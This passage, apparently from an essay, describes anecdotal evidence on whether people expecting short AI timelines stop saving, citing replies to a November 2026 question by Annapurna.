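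There is little evidence beyond anecdotes like Soares's about how people who expect death or abundance save and spend. In November 2026, Annapurna asked whether shorter timelines had led anyone to stop saving. The first two people to reply both opposed stopping, and one of them had become more careful with money. Another person, who compared short timelines to a terminal diagnosis, said they were still saving for retirement but spending more freely and throwing more parties.
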